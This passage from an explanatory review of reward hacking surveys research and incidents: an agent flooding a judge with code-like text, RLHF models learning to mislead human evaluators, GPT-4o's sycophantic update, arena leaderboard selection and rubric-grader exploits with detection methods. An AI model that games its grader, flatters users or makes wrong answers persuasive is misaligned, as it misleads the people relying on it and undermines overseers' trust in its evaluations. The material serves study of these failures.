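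Exposure alone would not have predicted this. The difference is probably that Lyu and colleagues' patterns work on any question, so rewarding a pattern on one problem makes the model more likely to use it on others. A wrong program that happens to pass the tests for one problem is usually no help with the next, and training also reinforces correct programs for the same problem, which earn the same reward. Results were similarly mixed for rubric judges with deliberately injected biases. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the policy never exploited two of the eight biases.

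Short experiments can also miss exploits that a longer run would find. Suppose a policy writes one kind of bad answer once in 10,000 tries and the grader always accepts it. If that rate stayed constant, the policy would be rewarded for it about 8 times in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, which had 76,800 answers, and about 530 times in a run the size of R1-Zero's, with about 5.3 million. In the small runs, patterns became exploits after a number of rewards in the range that includes 530. Rewards spread so thinly may have less effect, because other updates can make the behaviour disappear between them, and nobody has tested the relationship between number of rewards and exploitation at that scale.

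### An exploit that nobody planted

Researchers at Meta encountered an exploit of this kind while training an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks in a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps. The grader compares the agent's actions with a list of the actions the task requires. It uses exact checks for details such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model for free text such as the wording of a message.

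In the search tasks, only the agent's final message to the user counts, so the result depends heavily on the language model that judges it. During reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill this message with text that looked like increasingly complex code. The text overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted wrong answers. A style check that works the same way for every task stopped the exploit in later experiments.

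The published grader agrees closely with human markers. In a test on 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those it passed were correct. The researchers had trained the agent against an initial version and discovered a weakness when the agent exploited it. The paper doesn't report whether that version was equally accurate.

The text became more complex as training went on, which suggests that the agent reached the exploit in stages, each earning enough reward to lead to the next. The starting policy may never have written anything like the final version. If so, measuring how often it wrote that version before training would have given an exposure of zero.

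## Approval as the reward: flattery, persuasive errors and style

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by showing people examples of the robots' behaviour and asking which looked better. One task was to grasp a ball with a claw. As Rogero retells the story, the claw learned to hover in front of the ball, and the rater mistook this for a grasp. She was honest and was looking at the right thing, but from her viewpoint a claw in front of the ball looked much like a claw around it. Hovering was easier than grasping and earned the same approval.

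The method used to train the claw, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), became a standard way to train chatbots. The people who rate chatbots also judge an answer only by what they can see in the time they have.

### How approval becomes a number

People can't read millions of answers during training, so developers usually have raters compare a limited number of pairs and train a reward model on their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and its training adjusts the scores to match the raters' choices as closely as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula:

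chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If raters prefer right answers to wrong ones 80% of the time, the reward model scores a right answer about 1.39 points (the natural logarithm of 4) above a wrong one. Suppose that, between two equally correct answers, raters also prefer a confident tone to a hesitant one 60% of the time. Confidence then adds about 0.41 points. Suppose a bulleted list, extra length and a compliment to the user each add the same amount. A wrong answer with all four features gains about 1.62 points from its style, while a right answer with none of them gains 1.39 from being right. The reward model therefore predicts that raters would choose the wrong answer 56% of the time.

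The raters in this example care much more about correctness than about any one style feature. But the policy can put all four features in every answer, even when it can't give a correct one. The arithmetic is crude because it assumes that the features' effects add up, and a rater who saw all four at once might become suspicious. A reward model trained on few such answers could easily fail to predict that suspicion.

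If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of their style. The most persuasive answer then gets a positive advantage, and training makes its style more likely on other questions too.

Some developers avoid paying raters by having a language model judge the answers. The model's preferences then replace the raters', and it may have preferences that nobody has noticed.

### Wrong answers that people accept

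A reward model's mistakes are fairly easy to catch if they don't also fool people. Anyone reading a long, padded answer can see that it is padded. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training could also produce errors that fool people, as the claw did.

They used two tasks for which they could independently check whether an answer was right. In the first, a model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

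For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated one. In a pilot study, people had checked programs by writing 2.4 simple tests on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the human verdicts agreed with each other.

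Next, 35 people with experience of close reading and 10 students who knew Python each judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. They earned more for correct verdicts. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
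|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. To keep the comparison fair, the middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, people choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

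Carelessness alone does not explain the evaluators' mistakes. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. The untrained model's arguments often had obvious flaws, such as starting to defend one answer and ending with the other. The trained model argued consistently, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but had a fault that a student could easily find.

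Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing story

The result depends heavily on what information the model and the grader received during training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Passages in the reading task were about 5,000 tokens long, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before the policy received them. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were then impossible to answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument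 for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. For the general reward model, they then switched the policy to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no reward hacking.

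In a further run they kept the newer model but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, and they report that they still found no reward hacking, meaning that accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. That definition is narrow, because if the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the policy must be getting the extra reward for something other than being right. Accuracy hardly changed in the original experiment either.

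Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that a reward model without the passage fairly imitates a person without time to read it. The second argument is partly convincing. Reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes would require over 1,200 words a minute, roughly five times the normal rate, so the human judges can't have read most passages in full either. But the original paper presented its setup as ordinary practice and didn't mention that the reward model wasn't given the passage. A developer who found this omission in a real training run would probably fix it.

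Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, without human judges. In the programming setting, they found that the experiment's code truncated about a third of the prompts and limited answers to 384 tokens. This could itself encourage dense, unreadable programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

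The experiment is therefore still good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor the grader has access to the facts, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in a well-run project. Such a project can avoid cut-off passages, but some questions are too hard for the model even with all the information, and some answers are too hard for the grader to check. In those cases too, a more persuasive argument may be the easiest way to raise the score.

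### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Approval from a product's users is even cheaper than approval from paid raters, because users give it for free. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail. *Sycophancy* usually means a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

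The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

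Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In a hypothetical example, the main reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer, and a signal based on user approval adds 2. If either of two changes alone gives user approval 20% of the total weight, a flattering answer still loses 0.4 points overall. Together, the changes raise that weight to 40%, so the answer gains 0.2 points and training begins to encourage flattery. Testing each change separately would miss this problem. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

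Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results with the old one, people seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers who had talked to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

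OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update, mainly because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check because, like the reward, it measured whether users were pleased. It counted thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so if flattery had won approval in training, it would probably do so in the trial too. The testers supplied the only evidence that didn't depend on pleasing users. They were easy to overrule because they couldn't name or measure what they had noticed, although people can often judge quality without being able to define it.

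*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who presses the thumbs-up button is judging one reply. They may enjoy reading encouragement to quit their job but see it quite differently a couple of months later.

OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence was qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. The post includes no figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become or how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the change.

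### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced the goblin habit to the reward for the "Nerdy" persona, and how the habit spread to replies that didn't use that persona. Rogero's short account leaves out both.

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming.

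The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which partly explains this, but they didn't mention goblins.

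OpenAI then compared outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not describe what this reward was trained on, so it isn't clear whether the preference for goblins came from people or from a model. Either way, the reward was for a style that is hard to define, and a creature in a metaphor was an easy sign of it.

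The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions of creatures rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The policy used the same weights with and without the instructions, and what it learned in one setting carried over to others.

OpenAI then trained models on earlier outputs, so mentions of goblins could spread without the reward. Some of those outputs contained goblins, and a model that learned to imitate them became more likely to write about goblins and could pass on more of them. Any later reward for creatures would then have had more examples to reinforce.

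OpenAI retired the persona in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after that. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy persona. Its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that OpenAI instructed the model, in its coding app, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

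This fault was small, and its history is unusually clear. It was also easy to trace because a program can count the word "goblin". If the same reward had favoured a slightly condescending tone, OpenAI would have had no such word to search for.

It would also have been hard to catch by rating answers more carefully. One "little goblin" can be charming, as OpenAI says. The problem was how often they appeared, and a grader who sees one answer at a time cannot mark it down for resembling many others.

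### Llama 4 and the arena

Approval can also shape a model without being its training reward, if a company uses approval to choose between versions. The best-known public measure of approval is Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models in the arena shortly before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. The arena did not require companies to publish the scores of private versions, so a company could enter many and announce only the best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete in the arena, and they disclose that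 their experience there prompted the study.

To show what chance alone could do, *The Leaderboard Illusion* compares two identical copies of one Cohere model entered under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the 17-point difference is unremarkable, as LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. But a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this uncertainty. If 27 equally good versions had scores this uncertain, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average.

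LMArena replies that such luck soon disappears, because visitors keep voting on the model after its release. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero with further votes. It also says that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that it published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024. It rejects the paper's claim that private testing can add 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. The paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in its summary but about 50 points from 20 in its detailed discussion.

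LMArena has the stronger argument about luck. The more lasting effect comes from real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The confidence intervals overlap, so some of that gap may be chance, but versions that differ in style or training will often differ in how well they please voters. LMArena considers it good if the arena helps companies find their best models. The arena does this if the version that wins the most votes is also the best one.

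The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the paper, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well in the arena, regardless of the model's quality. Collecting more votes will not correct this, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from the arena. Raising this data's share of the training examples from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the gain may not carry over to real voters. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can get much better at a popular kind of test without getting much better in general.

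None of this shows that Meta's private testing made Llama 4 worse. The researchers could see that Meta had entered the 27 versions but not how they scored, so they couldn't tell how Meta used the results. But with that many entries, Meta could have selected strongly for whatever arena voters like. LMArena has since said that if a company tests more than 10 versions at once, it will label the released model's score provisional until that model has collected another 2,000 votes.

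### A judge with a taste for nonsense

A language model that replaces human raters can have stranger preferences than they do. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, describes how Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate short texts out of ten for literary quality. He began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made the text steadily more far-fetched by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon.

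His most extreme phrases, such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", mean almost nothing. The models rated them highly, and consistently higher than the plain text, even when they reasoned before answering. Outside fiction, adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the model's assessment of it.

Heilig's tests, which covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, have not been peer reviewed. He noticed that after he published a similar experiment in August 2025, GPT began to describe some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He takes this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had taught it to recognise them. If so, later tests with the same phrases would understate the problem.

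The tests show a blind spot in a judge, but they don't establish how OpenAI trained any model or that a judge of this kind ever supplied a reward for fiction. Few models write about eschatons unprompted, so even a judge with this blind spot would have little such text to reward.

They do write milder versions. The blog Astral Codex Ten discusses an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist on fiction by DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's experimental writing model. Both models relied on what he calls "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that impress a reader for a moment. Many simply join something abstract to something physical, as when a character's laughter pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber". The phrase makes sense, and a reader might admire it once, but like the goblins, such phrases become tiresome when they appear in every paragraph.

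Astral Codex Ten suggests that the models learned these tricks because raters with little training rewarded them. This is a guess about both models, and for R1 it is at best incomplete, because R1's reward model for general questions was trained on the judgments of another language model, DeepSeek-V3. If R1's style came from that reward, DeepSeek-V3's judgments were at least partly responsible. Heilig's results make this more plausible, but he tested GPT models, and it would take a separate experiment to show whether DeepSeek-V3 has the same weakness.

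Henry Shevlin, a University of Cambridge researcher who was not involved in Heilig's work, doubts that people are so different from language models. He told AFP that almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots and biases, so we should expect language models to have them too. The people who accepted 70% of a model's wrong answers in three minutes and the users who liked the flattering GPT-4o support his view.

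Shevlin's point is a good reason not to treat human approval as the standard that a machine judge fails to reach. It is less reassuring about training, where it matters little whether a person or a machine makes an error if the policy can learn to cause it. A single model used as the judge also applies the same preferences to every answer, while a varied group of people will at least disagree about some of them. Shevlin warns that processes with little human oversight are open to exploitation, and gives the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions. An author who wanted to exploit such a reviewer would first have to discover its weakness, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy can come across a weakness by trial and error, and the reward then reinforces the behaviour that exploits it.

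## Rubrics as the reward: grading errors and missing criteria

A rubric is an attempt to write down what makes an answer good, which a vote or a thumbs-up doesn't record. It lists weighted criteria for answers to one particular question, and a grader decides whether an answer meets each one. Developers use rubrics for medical advice, scientific explanation and other work that no program can check. People can read a rubric before training starts, and afterwards they can see which criteria contributed to an answer's score.

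### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical formula. A language model reads the question, the answer and the rubric, and sets *g* = 1 for each criterion that holds and *g* = 0 for each that doesn't. Each criterion has a weight *w*, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable. The reward is

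*R* = [ Σ *w* · *g* (desirable criteria) + Σ |*w*| · (1 − *g*) (undesirable criteria) ] / Σ |*w*| (all criteria).

An answer earns a criterion's weight by doing something desirable or by avoiding something undesirable, and the total always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose somebody asks how to treat a sprained ankle. The rubric has five criteria of equal weight: the answer mentions rest, ice, compression, elevation and when to see a doctor. A short, correct answer that mentions three of these scores 0.6. A longer answer mentions all five and scores 1.0, even though it also claims that ice should stay on for three hours at a time and that a sprain never needs an X-ray. If these two answers formed a group, training would make the longer one more probable.

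Only a large penalty changes this. If a sixth criterion, "contains a false medical claim", has a weight of −1, the short answer earns 4 points out of 6 and the long one earns 5. The short answer scores higher only if the penalty is more than 2 points. Because the criterion is a yes-or-no question, an answer that already contains one false claim can also add ten more without losing more points.

The grader applied the original rubric correctly, because the long answer covered all five topics and no criterion checked whether its claims were true. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists *missing criteria* as a rubric defect, in which the question implies a requirement that a grader could check but no criterion covers it. A *grading error* occurs when the rubric has the right criterion but the grader wrongly gives credit for it. Using a better grader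 reduces grading errors but doesn't add missing criteria to the rubric.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI ran an experiment that separates grading errors from missing criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions in some runs and 19,806 science questions in others, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. In each field, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, graded another. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were never used as rewards. Any gap between the grader's score and the panel's therefore comes from how they apply the rubric.

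Every 25 training steps, the researchers used 300 test questions to collect the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the grader gives 100 new credits of equal weight and all three members reject 65, the rate is 65%.

| Training grader | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Judgements that wrongly gave credit | Exploitation rate during training |
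|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the score from the grader kept rising. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

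The exploitation rate is much higher than the grader's overall error rate because it ignores criteria that the policy met all along. It could also rise without any increase in exploitation, because a grader whose verdicts vary at random will always produce some new credits, and these make up a larger share of all new credits once real improvement slows. But random variation doesn't explain why the weak grader's score kept rising after the panel's had stopped.

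The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with the verdicts of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well, at around 80, so some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only about four to six points lower. As with the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, a modest difference in accuracy on ordinary answers went with a large difference in what the policy learned to exploit.

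### What the graders wrongly credited

Across the four runs, the training graders gave 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit when the answer met only some of them. Usually the criterion required two things and the answer supplied one, even though the grading instructions said to give credit only if every part was there. In 34.6%, the grader credited the answer with something it hadn't stated. For example, an answer might recommend a treatment without giving the reason the criterion asked for. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted a related idea in place of the right one, or gave credit because the answer was on the right topic.

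The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types hardly changed between graders, between fields or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general difficulties in grading by rubric, not quirks of one model. This is plausible, but language models from a single family wrote and sorted the explanations, and the way they describe errors may have made the mix look more uniform than it was.

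Some grading errors are cruder. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a question about a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to save her mother. The rubric required the answer to state clearly that nobody should override the child's refusal, but it concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99, while DeepSeek-V3.1 rated it 1.96. The criterion was explicit, so the disagreement came from how strictly each model applied it.

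*MetaRubric* (2026) explains how one such error can redirect training. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, one of which is that the answer tells the patient to go to hospital. One answer meets that criterion and two others. Another says only that the patient should "seek appropriate care", but meets three of the other four criteria. Both should score 0.6. If the grader accepts the vague phrase as a referral to hospital, the second answer scores 0.8 and gets the larger advantage. When this happens across many questions, the policy learns to write general statements instead of the specific advice the rubric requires.

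### Knowing when to stop

The weak grader's errors also affected results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark answers to 1,000 of its questions. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They say the model lost 25% of its gain, but the loss is about 19% when calculated from the scores they report. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end.

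In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise and fall with another model, Qwen3-8B. Their training grader was also GPT-4o-mini, and they checked the results with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. On the harder part of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. On a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were simply too strict by a constant amount, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't start falling while the training grader's kept rising. In nearly all the disagreements, the training grader gave credit that the stronger judge refused.

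To detect such a peak without an expensive panel, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the same policy would find each answer, first without the rubric and then with it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

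If the averages are −0.8 and −0.5, the gap is −0.3, so each token is typically about 74% as probable when the policy can't see the rubric. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked. In medical runs with the weak grader and policies of three sizes, stopping where the gap peaked left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the grader's peak. These differences are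 small because the panel's score fell only slightly after its peak.

The untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when its instructions included the rubric. After training with the weak grader, but without seeing the rubric, it never scored above 0.38. So the model could already meet most of the criteria when told what they were, and much of what it had to learn was which criteria to expect.

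### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, researchers have to work out afterwards which grader errors the policy exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding an error themselves. Their testbed, CHERRL, has one judge that marks each answer against the rubric and another that checks only for a chosen feature, which adds 0.5 to the reward if present. They record the two components separately, so they can see when the policy begins to benefit from the bonus.

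Wang and colleagues tested four biases, which favoured particular words, kind or reassuring phrases, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of tasks, HealthBench and a collection of instruction-following problems called VerInstruct. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. The exceptions were the kind phrases on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that both were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover, which would fit the idea of exposure.

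They dated the start of each exploit to the step at which the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for these two conditions and used the most frequent result.

| Bias and tasks | Odds ratio | Exploit began at step | Step estimated by the detection agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind phrases, HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
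| Particular words, HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Particular words, VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it happens to appear in. The pattern is clear but rests on six runs, and the feature with the highest odds ratio was only the third that the policy learned to exploit. The ratio also doesn't measure how often the policy used the feature at the start, which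 mattered a great deal in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

Exploits usually spread fast once they had begun. The three-part format spread more slowly, probably because it was difficult for the small model. When the researchers simply asked for the format, the model produced it in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage also varied. Training without an added bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with bonuses for particular words or kind phrases still raised it slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

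Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training records. It receives the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its estimates for the six runs were off by 120 steps in total. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model behind it. Two simpler monitors read three answers at each of 16 points in training and judged each point separately. Each missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and seeing the scores didn't help. An answer that ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more looks harmless on its own.

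In the run that rewarded kind phrases, the agent's timing was off by only seven steps, but it wrongly attributed the problem to padding with commentary. All six runs contained an exploit, so the test does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### When the rubric itself is the problem

Even a grader with no planted biases and few errors of its own doesn't ensure better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong grader. The three panel members judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

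They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities, without using the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, the quality that a list of things to mention captures best. Overall quality declined more than twice as much with the weak grader as with the strong one. In science, the strong grader nearly prevented the decline, but the judges without a rubric still preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of questions.

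The self-internalization gap did not reveal this. In both runs with the strong grader, it kept moving towards zero until the end, because it measures how closely the policy approaches the rubric and therefore doesn't capture anything the rubric omits.

### Judges without a rubric are proxies too

This finding depends on the reliability of the judges who worked without a rubric, and no doctor compared the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked these judges to score the five qualities in the table before giving an overall rating, to count false claims, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. In effect, the judges used a short general rubric that penalised the kind of answer the trained model tended to give.

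*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) helps to test the objection with a separate experiment. After Qwen3-4B was trained on RubricHub's medical questions, two models compared its answers with the untrained model's without using a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 93.6%. In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 90.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.2%, so a developer could have reached either conclusion depending on which judge they used.

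The medical result has better support because the researchers also used physician-written criteria that played no part in training. These criteria test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the particular user. Scores on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, the kind of measure rewarded in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

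A dislike of long answers does not seem to explain all of these results, because a model trained to write answers 42% shorter scored 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, almost as low as before. A language model still applied those criteria, so this evidence depends partly on machine judgement. But several imperfect measures in medicine agree, and the simplest explanation is that the answers did get worse. The evidence from science is much weaker.

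### Does the cause lie in what rubrics leave out?

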